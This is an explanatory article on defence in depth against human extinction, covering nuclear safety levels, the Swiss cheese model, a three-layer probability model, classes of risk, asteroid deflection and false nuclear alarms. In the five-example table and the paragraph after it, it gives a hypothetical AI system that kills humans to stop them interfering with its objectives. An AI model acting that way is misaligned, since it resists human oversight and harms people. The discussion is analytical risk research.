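# Defence in depth against human extinction

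## What defence in depth means and what it is meant to prevent

Defence in depth means using several successive safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The idea began as a military strategy. Nuclear engineers adopted it in the 1960s and early 1970s, and versions of it have since spread to aviation, medicine and computer security. More recently, a few researchers have applied it to human extinction. They ask what keeps a catastrophe from starting, what keeps one that has started from becoming global, and what would keep some people alive in a global catastrophe.

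### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of every human being. An engineered virus would cause it only by killing everyone, including people on remote islands; if it killed 99 per cent of people, some 80 million would survive. The astronomer Carl Sagan held that the difference between these two outcomes is far greater than the last one per cent of deaths, because survivors could have descendants. Jebari (2014) takes up this point in *Existential Risks*, arguing that trillions of people may be yet to come if humanity lasts about ten million years, which he gives as the average for a successful mammal species. People who hold that only those already alive matter will reject this argument, though Jebari considers theirs a minority view.

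*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, defines a global catastrophe as a worldwide event severe enough to threaten the future of civilisation, whether or not it kills everyone. Many writers use a lower threshold. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 volume on the subject, put it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of the book. Jebari requires at least 10 million deaths on at least two continents. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, meets both of these lower thresholds, yet civilisation continued. The stricter threshold suits the study of extinction better because an event that met it would be a real step towards extinction. A nuclear war whose smoke ruined harvests on every continent for years would meet it, even if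 a billion people survived the famine.

Collapse is the breakdown of a society's central government, infrastructure and advanced technology. The usual example is the fall of the Roman Empire in the west. That collapse was regional, and later societies rebuilt what it had destroyed. Heavy loss of life does not always lead to collapse. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of medieval Europe's population, but its institutions survived.

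An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which nobody ever recovered or a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived under it. The US Congress used a narrower definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. As quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, the Act defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which leaves out permanent dictatorship. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge such outcomes but set them aside, so their account of layered defence concerns only extinction.

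### From the battlefield to the reactor

Defence in depth is a military strategy that spreads troops and fortifications over a wide belt of ground behind the front line, so that the defender still has forces left if an attacker breaks through. The attacker can advance, but it loses time and men at each position, its supply lines lengthen and its flanks are exposed. Concentric castles worked on this principle, with ditches, outer walls, inner walls and a keep. At the Battle of Kursk in 1943, the Red Army wore down the German offensive with several prepared lines and then counter-attacked. The defender must, however, plan to give up ground that may hold towns, factories and people.

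To keep radioactive material from escaping, early reactor designers put physical barriers around it. A typical water-cooled reactor has four: the solid fuel itself, the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed boundary of the cooling system and the containment structure. Because an overheating core can damage these barriers one after another, engineers added levels of equipment and procedures to protect them.

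Defence in depth at nuclear plants generally had three levels at first: cautious design, control of the plant in operation, and safety systems for accidents that the designers had foreseen. The accident at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 drew attention to human error. Research on severe accidents also showed that operators usually have substantial time to save the core after the first fault, and plant staff began preparing to use that time. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the emphasis shifted to regulation, organisations' attitudes to safety, and emergency plans for the surrounding population.

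According to *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017), the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first described five levels of defence in depth in 1988. The group developed them in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), known as INSAG-10.

| Level | Aim | Main means | Examples at a power plant |
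|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation | Choice of site, proven materials, staff training |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance | Automatic limits on reactor power and coolant pressure |
| 3 | Control accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features; accident procedures | Systems that prevent core damage after a coolant pipe breaks |
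| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Extra measures; accident management | Filtered vents on the containment; emergency use of any fresh water |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant | Sheltering, evacuation, control of foodstuffs |

Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. The group puts prevention first because a plant in its normal state behaves predictably, while a plant that has left that state tends to perform worse, so later measures are less certain to work. The later levels are still compulsory. The group thinks that dropping evacuation plans because the first four levels look strong would contradict the whole approach. Having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant with one of them missing, and good accident management does not excuse a poor design.

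The group admits that successive, independent levels of defence might not be feasible for some events, such as the thick steel vessel around the core bursting without warning. Engineers therefore take several precautions with the vessel itself, through the choice of material, regular inspection and extra strength.

The scheme has remained in use since the Fukushima accidents of 2011. In *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017), Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud concluded that the accidents raised many questions about nuclear safety but confirmed the merits of the concept. All three are engineers at EDF, the French power company, so this is a judgement from inside the industry. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still divides defence in depth into five levels.

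### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, an article for medical readers, Reason (2000) compared the defences of a hospital or an industrial plant to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hole in one slice does not normally cause harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through all of them. Reason added that in real defences the holes keep opening, closing and moving.

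He traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually brief. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions, which may lie dormant for years, come from earlier decisions by designers, builders and managers. They include unreliable alarms and unworkable procedures. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target, because an organisation can find and correct them before an accident but can seldom foresee the exact slip an operator will make.

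The model comes directly from nuclear practice. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace its first version to a conversation in a pub in 1987 between Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the cheese image a few years later.

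The safety researcher Nancy Leveson objected in 2011 that the model treats the barriers as independent and the alignment of their holes as partly a matter of chance. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model, but replied that he had never meant it as a scientific model of that kind. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a drawing that people from different professions can share. They also report a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger which suggests that people agree less about what the drawing means than they think. Most of the health professionals he surveyed agreed that repairing a hole makes a system safer, but few chose the answer that adding another barrier does. The model is a good way to explain how an accident got through the barriers, but it gives no way to estimate how often that will happen.

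### Redundancy, diversity, safety margins and fail-safe design

Defence in depth means using a series of safeguards, each of which deals with failures that get past the ones before it. Fire protection in an office building is an example. Safe wiring and materials that do not burn easily make a fire less likely to start. If one starts anyway, sprinklers attack it. Fire doors and fire-resistant walls confine a fire that the sprinklers cannot put out, and protected staircases let people escape if it still spreads.

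Redundancy means having more than one safeguard that can do the same job. If the sprinklers have two pumps and need only one, either one can fail without harm. But a tenth pump would not help people on the upper floors once the fire had outgrown the sprinklers. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* draws the same distinction for the fences and other physical barriers that protect a nuclear site. They all detect or delay intruders, and both functions depend on a response force. Adding more barriers gives redundancy within one function, which is less than defence in depth as nuclear safety engineers understand it.

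Diversity means making safeguards differ in design, operator or principle so that one fault does not defeat them all. If a plant has one electric pump and one diesel pump, for example, a power cut does not stop both. INSAG-10 recommends diversity against faults introduced in design, manufacture or maintenance. It recommends physical separation against hazards such as fire, which can destroy both pumps if they are in the same room.

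A safety margin is spare capacity beyond the load the designer expects. If an architect expects the worst fire to burn for an hour and specifies a wall that resists fire for two, the wall has a margin of one hour. Jebari describes the same idea as a safety factor, the ratio between the greatest load a system can bear and the load its designers allow. The wall's safety factor is two. A designer can add a margin without knowing in advance why the estimate will turn out wrong. Perhaps the tenants stored more paper than the plans allowed for, or the fire brigade came late. But the protection still depends on one wall, and a hole cut for a new cable may let the fire through.

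In a fail-safe design, a component's failure leaves the system in a safe state. For example, an electromagnet holding a fire door open releases it when the power fails, and the door swings shut. Some people misunderstand "fail-safe" to mean that a system cannot fail. Jebari prefers "safe fail" for a design whose makers expect failure and have made it less harmful.

Well-protected buildings and nuclear plants both use redundancy, diversity, margins and fail-safe components to make individual safeguards more dependable. Defence in depth concerns what happens after a safeguard has failed.

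### Why two weak safeguards can make a strong one

Suppose that the sprinklers fail to stop one fire in ten, and that the fire doors also fail one time in ten. Out of 1,000 fires, 100 get past the sprinklers. The doors stop 90 of those and let 10 through. The two safeguards therefore fail together one time in a hundred:

1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100

A third safeguard of the same modest quality would bring the figure down to one in a thousand.

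INSAG-10 points out a second benefit in the case of reactors. When there are several independent levels of defence, each needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can measure from ordinary experience. A fire officer can use records of a few hundred fires to check a claim that a safeguard fails one time in ten, but the same records would hardly test a claim that a building's only safeguard fails once in a thousand fires.

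The multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently, meaning that the doors are no more likely to fail in fires that defeat the sprinklers than in any other fire. If a landlord never has the sprinklers inspected and also lets tenants wedge the doors open, the doors fail in the same fires as the sprinklers, and the true chance that both fail is close to one in ten. Anyone who relies on the multiplication therefore has to show separately that the safeguards have no common weakness.

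### From engineering to extinction

Jebari, then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, applied these tools to human extinction in a paper published online in 2014 and in print in 2015. Most earlier work had dealt with known threats one at a time. He focused on threats that nobody has yet thought of, which he called "black swan extinction events", after Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for rare, hard-to-predict events of great impact. An analyst cannot calculate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of. Engineers face a milder form of this problem when they build a complex system they only partly understand, so they give up some performance to protect against their own mistaken assumptions.

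Jebari thought two of their methods carried over especially well. The first is the safety factor. Humanity already has something like one in its large numbers and its spread over most of the Earth's land, since few plausible events would reach everyone. The second is a series of safety barriers. Jebari required that each barrier be enough to prevent the failure by itself, and that the barriers be independent and as different as possible. His example is a medieval fortress with a moat, high walls, soldiers ready to pour boiling oil, and sometimes a secret way out for the nobility. The barrier he proposed for humanity, isolated underground refuges with people living in them at all times, corresponds to the secret way out.

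In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who cite Jebari, looked beyond a single barrier to the whole course of a catastrophe. They call their layers of defence prevention, response and resilience. These layers are looser than Jebari's barriers, since each groups all the measures that act at the same stage, the boundaries between them are not sharp, and one measure may help at more than one stage.

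## The three-layer model of how a catastrophe becomes extinction

To end humanity, a catastrophe has to start, become global and reach everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place one layer of defence against each step. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, response lowers the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

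Much of this protection is unplanned. New kinds of event happen all the time and many hurt people, but almost none could cause extinction. People tend to expand activities that help them and give up those that harm them, so a process that harms many people must either need little help from them or get round this tendency. Once serious harm is obvious, people often cooperate to limit it. The harm can become global only if something hinders that cooperation or it already has too much momentum to stop. Even then, some people go for months without outside contact, and others have stored several years' food. A pandemic that reached every city might miss a crew spending the winter at an Antarctic research station.

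### The formula

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the chance that a given threat causes extinction within some period, such as the years to 2100, as a product:

p = c × g × e

- c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
- g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started.
- e is the chance that humanity dies out, given that the catastrophe has become global.

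Each factor is a pass-through probability, the chance that a threat gets past a layer given that it got past every earlier one, so a low value means a strong layer.

Suppose that the threat is an engineered virus and that, purely for illustration, c is 0.1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.01. Then:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002

That is one chance in 5,000. Out of 10,000 possible futures, the virus would cause a catastrophe in 1,000, a global catastrophe in 200 and human extinction in two. If e were 0.5 instead, it would cause extinction in 100. A threat is most dangerous when it has a real chance of getting past all three layers.

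Because of the words "given that", the factor g covers only catastrophes that have already got past prevention, and these may be worse than average. Terrorists might choose a virus because it spreads before symptoms appear, which would make the outbreak harder to contain than a typical one. An analyst who estimated g from records of ordinary outbreaks would then get a figure that is too low. If each factor is properly conditional, the product is correct even when the layers share a weakness. The calculation for sprinklers and fire doors needed the two to be independent because it used the doors' failure rate across all fires, not just those that had got past the sprinklers.

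Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not estimate all three factors for any real threat, but they say g is close to 1 for a large asteroid, because little could keep the damage from becoming global after the impact. They use the formula mainly for comparison. Halving any one factor halves p, and their advice on spending starts from that fact.

### How a catastrophe starts

A natural risk, such as an asteroid or a deadly natural pandemic, originates outside human control. People may still be able to prevent it, for instance by deflecting the asteroid. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort all other risks by how many people it takes to set them off and what those people know and intend.

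| What the people involved know and intend | A few people can set it off | Many people must take part |
|---|---|---|
| They do not foresee the harm | Unseen risk: a physics experiment with an unknown danger | Latent risk: a common product whose harm appears decades later |
| They foresee the harm but do not intend it | Accident risk: an engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory | Commons risk: countries keep burning fossil fuels because none wants to cut back alone |
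| They intend harm | Malicious risk: terrorists release a pathogen | Conflict risk: major powers go to war |

The line between "few" and "many" lies somewhere around 100,000 to a million people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think most plausible threats fall well to one side of it, requiring either a small group, such as a company or a military unit, or something like the whole population of a major power. This affects prevention because a laboratory can make an accident less likely by tightening its own rules, but a country cannot end a commons risk by cutting its own emissions if other countries keep emitting.

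An activity can change class as people learn more about it. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it caused disease, so its harm was latent, though it never threatened extinction. Climate change was also latent for decades, but it now looks more like a commons risk because governments know that emissions do damage and still struggle to coordinate cuts. Part of the risk may still be latent if the climate is much more sensitive than scientists expect.

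People can intend harm without intending extinction. A risk is malicious if a small group wants to do widespread damage, even if its members expect most of humanity to survive. Similarly, in most wars each side harms the other as a means to some further aim.

### How a catastrophe becomes global

At this stage the classes depend on how much damage a catastrophe has done by the time people can first react, and on how it grows afterwards.

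A large risk is global from the start. When a big asteroid strikes, no one has a chance to contain the damage while it is still small. Astronomers may see the asteroid years ahead, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not count this as responding to small-scale damage, because no damage has happened yet.

A leverage risk starts small and grows enormously in a few steps, usually through a system designed to concentrate power or control. For example, a few people in a chain of command can start a nuclear war, and an attack on a weak point in key infrastructure can have effects far beyond the place attacked.

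A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does when each patient infects a few others. Most cascades continue without anyone deciding that they should. Escalating wars are the main exception, since leaders choose each step.

A cascade usually gives people more chances to intervene, and early action may achieve much more than late action. Leverage leaves few chances, but blocking a single step can prevent most of the damage. Intervening is harder in both cases when people don't trust one another enough to act together. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) lists the erosion of trust and cooperation, and the capacity to bypass established means of response and recovery, among the features of hazards that can escalate. In the three-layer model, both would raise g.

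### How a global catastrophe ends in extinction

Some threats could kill everyone directly. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be, such as a deadly burst of gamma rays from space or enough poison in the atmosphere. A vector risk travels with people, as a lethal virus with a long incubation period might, but to cause extinction the virus would also have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a shelter. In an agency risk, someone deliberately tries to reach everybody. The attackers, who may or may not be human, can anticipate plans for survival and act against them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider a threat that reaches everyone by chance, but set it aside as too unlikely.

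Other threats could cause extinction indirectly, by leaving survivors who later die out. A habitat risk damages the environment until it can no longer easily support human life. Dust from an asteroid impact might stop crops growing for many years, or an environmental change might keep births below replacement level. A capability risk removes something a society needs to survive in the long term. For example, civilisation might collapse and never recover, leaving people unable to deal with a later danger. Extinction could then take hundreds or thousands of years.

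### Five examples

Each threat belongs to one class at each stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify five examples as follows.

| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus that causes a pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm leads to nuclear war and a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
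| A conventional proxy war escalates to nuclear war, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The two nuclear wars involve the same weapons but begin and end differently. In the false-alarm war, a faulty warning system convinces a government that it is under attack, and the government launches what is in fact the first strike. Smoke from the fires then darkens the sky, harvests fail and everyone eventually dies. In the escalating war, leaders use nuclear weapons on purpose. Some people survive the aftermath, but their descendants never rebuild an advanced society, and they die out in another disaster that such a society could easily have avoided.

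The best safeguards therefore differ too. More reliable warning systems would make the false-alarm war less likely, but would do much less to stop leaders from escalating on purpose. Food produced without sunlight would help in a nuclear winter, while survivors of the escalating war would have more need for the knowledge and tools to rebuild. "Nuclear war" is too broad a category for choosing between these measures, and anyone estimating its total risk has to estimate c, g and e separately for each path from the first event to extinction.

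The AI example has become dated since 2020. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called it unseen because nobody then knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave in this way. They also thought the risk might be cascading, if the system improved through many quick steps rather than one leap. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), concern about extinction from AI is now widespread among prominent figures, but few accounts explain step by step how it would happen. An accident risk is one that people foresee and partly understand. The AI example now falls between an unseen risk and an accident risk, because many people foresee the danger but understand little about how it would happen.

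The classes do not show where the world's defences are weakest. When a reader asked Cotton-Barratt and colleagues online whether society spends too little on some classes of risk, one of the three replied that he had not thought it through.

### Cases at the boundaries

A vaccine stockpile does nothing until an outbreak has begun, and its main effect is to keep that outbreak from becoming global. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore count such measures as response rather than prevention, even though governments prepare them in advance. Their usage is wider than that of the United Nations disaster-risk office, which reserves "response" for emergency services and public assistance during and immediately after a disaster.

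A measure's layer depends on which factor in the formula it lowers, not on when it is taken. Storing the same vaccine on a remote island, for survivors to use after a global pandemic, would lower e and so belong to resilience. Some measures lower two factors. A large grain reserve, for example, might keep a failed harvest from becoming a global famine, and might also feed survivors if the famine came anyway. An analyst would have to account for its effect on both g and e.

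A catastrophe that killed 99.9999 per cent of people today would leave about 8,000 alive. It counts as an indirect extinction risk, because humanity would die out only if those survivors failed to recover. But it would still need some way of reaching almost everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that the classes for direct risks are therefore relevant too. Isolated communities might raise the number of survivors, while seeds, tools and contact between scattered groups would help the survivors recover.

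Now suppose that a war destroys industrial civilisation in this century and that nobody ever rebuilds it. Four hundred years later, an asteroid that the survivors' ancestors could have deflected kills everyone. In the three-layer model this is a capability risk, and the extinction counts as a result of the war. The case creates two problems for the formula:

- If p covers the years to 2100, the extinction falls outside the period even though the war falls inside it. It would be more consistent to apply the time limit only to the start of the catastrophe.
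- The asteroid has its own values of c, g and e. An analyst who added up the risks from war and from asteroids could count the same extinction twice.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that no clear line separates a capability risk from a risk factor, their term for an event that only weakens later defences. They also leave open how likely a collapse is to be permanent. An essay from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, argues that an extreme catastrophe could damage the culture and institutions on which scientific and social progress depend, and so expose humanity to other dangers for longer. This is a reason to take permanent collapse seriously, but not enough to estimate how likely it is. As the essay acknowledges, nobody understands the mechanisms of progress well, and there is essentially no historical precedent for a disaster on this scale.

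A permanent worldwide tyranny that killed no one would be an existential catastrophe, but e, and therefore p, would be zero. The regime would matter in the model only if it led to extinction later. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a society whose structure prevents it from adapting to new circumstances as one example of a capability risk. A rigid tyranny might fit that description.

The omission can change whether a safeguard seems worthwhile. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024, reprinted from 2018) discusses AI-enhanced surveillance, which could help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian government find and repress its opponents. Someone who looked only at extinction would count the benefit and might miss most of the harm. Replacing e with the chance of any permanent loss would bring tyranny into the formula, but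 the resilience layer would then need different safeguards, because food stores and remote islands do little for people already living under a worldwide regime.

### Two other ways to analyse a catastrophe

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies scenarios in more detail, by the critical system each one damages, how the damage spreads and the human failures that allow it. A critical system is one whose serious disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. After an asteroid impact, for example, dust spreads through the atmosphere, blocks sunlight and undermines the food system. The human failure is the lack of any technology to deflect the asteroid.

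Avin and colleagues sort critical systems into seven groups, from physical conditions and the cells of the body to ecosystems and technology. They divide the means of spread into global natural processes, human networks such as air travel, and replicators such as viruses, computer worms and ideas that people pass on. They look for failures at four levels: in individuals, between people, within institutions and beyond any single institution.

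This detail makes it easier to find measures that help against several threats. An asteroid, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all reduce sunlight enough to cause mass starvation, so a way of producing food without sunlight might help after any of them. In the three-layer model, the asteroid and the false-alarm war both end as habitat risks, a category that doesn't specify that the food system needs protecting. Avin and colleagues add that a measure's priority should also depend on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each threat, not just on how many threats it applies to.

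By considering human failure, Avin and colleagues also distinguish disasters that look alike once they are under way. Two pandemics could attack the same organs and spread through the same airports, even if one began because governments spent too little on monitoring disease in animals and the other because a virus escaped from a laboratory. The three-layer model would classify the first as a natural risk and the second as an accident. Avin and colleagues would also look for the causes of the laboratory accident, such as a lack of skill in individual workers, too few staff or bad incentives at the institution, and weak monitoring from outside. They give the Fukushima accident as a real example, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

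This part of their work is less developed than the rest. They compare eight scenarios by critical system and means of spread, but leave out human failures because including them would split each scenario into many finer ones. They also study the loss of a large part of the population, which need not end in extinction. Nothing in their scheme corresponds to e, so the scheme cannot distinguish a famine that leaves a billion survivors from one that leaves none. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added their endgame classes to make this distinction.

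Liu and colleagues object to the attention that researchers give to hazards, meaning outside sources of danger such as asteroids. They borrow a broader description from the study of ordinary disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In an earthquake, the hazard is the ground shaking, the vulnerability is the weakness of the buildings, and the exposure is their location in an earthquake zone. Strong buildings in the zone may stand, and weak buildings outside it are safe from earthquakes. Liu and colleagues warn that the expression is not a valid equation. Its multiplication signs show only that hazard, vulnerability and exposure interact, whereas c, g and e are probabilities that an analyst could in principle estimate and multiply.

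They then sort vulnerabilities by how people contribute to them. Some are inherent in being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, or from negligence, such as the world's dependence on a few staple crops. A few are intentional. Governments that keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning accept a higher risk of accident because they believe this readiness deters their enemies. People also accept exposure deliberately, as when the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, knowing the city would remain unsafe.

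Liu and colleagues use these categories to argue that extinction does not require a spectacular hazard. A society with deep weaknesses might collapse after a small shock, or after many shocks too minor for anyone to notice. They call this a "boring apocalypse". They draw on histories of past civilisations, some of which declined slowly while others fell suddenly after long periods of apparent stability. They think weaknesses that once destroyed a single civilisation could now endanger all societies, because societies are so closely connected.

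Such a decline fits awkwardly into the three-layer model, which requires a catastrophe with a beginning. If soils, institutions and public trust all deteriorate over a century, it is hard to say in which year prevention failed, and therefore to give c a value. Latent and commons risks cover some slow damage, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat much of the rest as risk factors. But an analyst who starts from a list of dramatic events could easily overlook slow decline.

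The categories in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* are less clear than those of the three-layer model. Liu and colleagues list AI at different points as a hazard, a vulnerability and an exposure. They also accept that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. A more serious limit is that the historical collapses they cite were regional and left survivors, both in the societies that fell and elsewhere. These cases support the claim that small shocks can bring down a fragile society, but they do not establish that such a collapse would kill everyone.

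## Preventing a catastrophe from starting

How to prevent a catastrophe depends on its source. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise starting, where possible, with the people who create a risk, since they often have the most power to reduce it. No one causes an asteroid impact, so preventing one means finding the asteroid early and deflecting it. Better equipment and procedures can prevent accidents, and keeping dangerous materials from terrorists can prevent attacks. Scientists can decide not to build a dangerous technology that does not exist yet.

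### Finding and deflecting asteroids

The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide. One of 1 kilometre could do damage worldwide, and one of 140 metres could devastate a region. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, about 95 per cent of the estimated total, and had about 50 left to find. They had found 11,373 wider than 140 metres, or 45 per cent, and had about 14,000 left to find. In February 2026, Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the share found in this larger group at about 40 per cent, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The European Space Agency estimates that astronomers have found only about 30 per cent of asteroids between 100 and 300 metres, according to a Russian news report, *Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный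 астероид* (2026).

The US Congress wanted NASA to find 90 per cent of the asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020, but NASA's inspector general found it far short of that goal. A new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, should speed up the search after its launch in 2027 or 2028. Most of the undiscovered asteroids could destroy a city or a region but not threaten humanity as a whole. The survey of large asteroids, which is nearly complete, matters more for preventing extinction. Comets from the outer solar system remain a gap because astronomers may see one only a year or so before it arrives.

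On 26 September 2022, NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one and was no danger to Earth. NASA had decided beforehand that the test would succeed if it changed the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. The orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the collision shortened it by 33 minutes (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, 2026), which is 27 times the minimum.

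Andrew Cheng and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2023 that DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. Much of this change came from debris flying off the surface, which pushed the asteroid the other way. At that speed, an asteroid drifts about 85 kilometres off course in a year. The drift can be about three times as large, because the push also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun. Even then, the asteroid would take about 25 years to move by the radius of the Earth, so a deflection of this kind depends on early discovery.

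How easily an asteroid can be deflected also depends on its size. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide has nearly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, and the spacecraft that hit Dimorphos would hardly affect it. Deflecting it would take far more powerful methods or far more time.

ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in late 2026. Its images, which ESA released on 25 November, show that the crater covers almost all of the side that DART hit, that the asteroid is tumbling chaotically and that hundreds of boulders are floating around it. Michael Kueppers, the mission's scientist, explained in The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026) that engineers need this information before they can use DART's technique on another asteroid. Hera should also help to establish the mass of Dimorphos, which is needed to work out how much momentum the collision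 transferred. No space agency has a deflection spacecraft ready to launch. Deflection also carries a risk, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth could in principle push one towards it.

### The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4

On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first alert outside an exercise. It concerned the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile had discovered on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed closest to Earth. Three centres, in California and Italy, calculated its orbit separately and found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By 27 January they agreed that the chance exceeded 1 per cent, the level at which IAWN must alert the United Nations and the world's space agencies. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the chance as 1.3 per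 cent.

The estimated chance of impact kept rising, to a peak of 3.1 per cent on 18 February, and then fell sharply. Astronomers expect this pattern when an asteroid is going to miss by a small distance. If they can narrow its position on the day of the possible impact to a strip 100 Earths wide, with the Earth somewhere inside and every position equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1 per cent. If better observations narrow the strip to 33 Earths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3 per cent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero. By 24 February the estimate for this asteroid was 0.004 per cent, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

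The space agencies' advisory group on missions met on 5 February. Asteroid 2024 YR4 already met the group's suggested conditions for planning a mission, but the group decided to wait until about the end of April, when the asteroid would fade from view and its orbit could not be measured any better for some years. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, judged that waiting would have lost little time. Patrick Michel, a member of IAWN's steering committee, told Scientific American that many countries on poor terms with one another had discussed the asteroid together (*A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*).

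The review also found weak points. The discovery came too late for useful radar measurements. When wildfires near Los Angeles forced most of NASA's orbit specialists to evacuate, one of them, Davide Farnocchia, continued the calculations from Idaho. The most serious gap was in deflection. NASA engineers calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have inspected the asteroid in early 2027, but Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said nobody could currently prepare such a mission that quickly.

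2024 YR4 was about 60 metres wide, so it could have wrecked a city but could not have threatened humanity. It is useful to the study of extinction as a drill. The warning system worked as designed, but if the chance of impact had risen to 100 per cent, the world would have had under eight years to build a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid, using a method it had tested only once.

### A false warning of nuclear attack

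Countries with nuclear weapons run warning systems so they can react before enemy missiles land. A false alarm could start a nuclear war.

One of the best-documented false alarms began at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described it that October in a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Screens at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles on their way from Soviet submarines. Eighteen seconds later, the screens showed many more. The officer on duty ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

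His staff then telephoned NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that ran the warning system. NORAD's satellites and radars had detected no launch. The screens cleared but soon showed an attack by land-based missiles, and screens at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines. The duty officer at the Pentagon called senior commanders into an emergency telephone conference, and in Hawaii the flying command post of the US Pacific forces took off. The officers in the conference saw that the numbers on the screens formed no sensible pattern and that the sensors had still detected no launch, so they ended the alert.

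A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the false warning. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Three days later, engineers were running the same equipment to trace the fault when it produced another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines again.

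The comparison with the satellites and radars stopped the alarm. It worked because the chip sat between NORAD's computers and the distant screens, where the chip could not affect the data NORAD received from its sensors. A second set of screens would have been a poor check, since those at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command were both wrong. The comparison would also have been weaker if the sensors had been at fault. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight as missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to rely on his own doubts and on the lack of any confirmation from ground radar.

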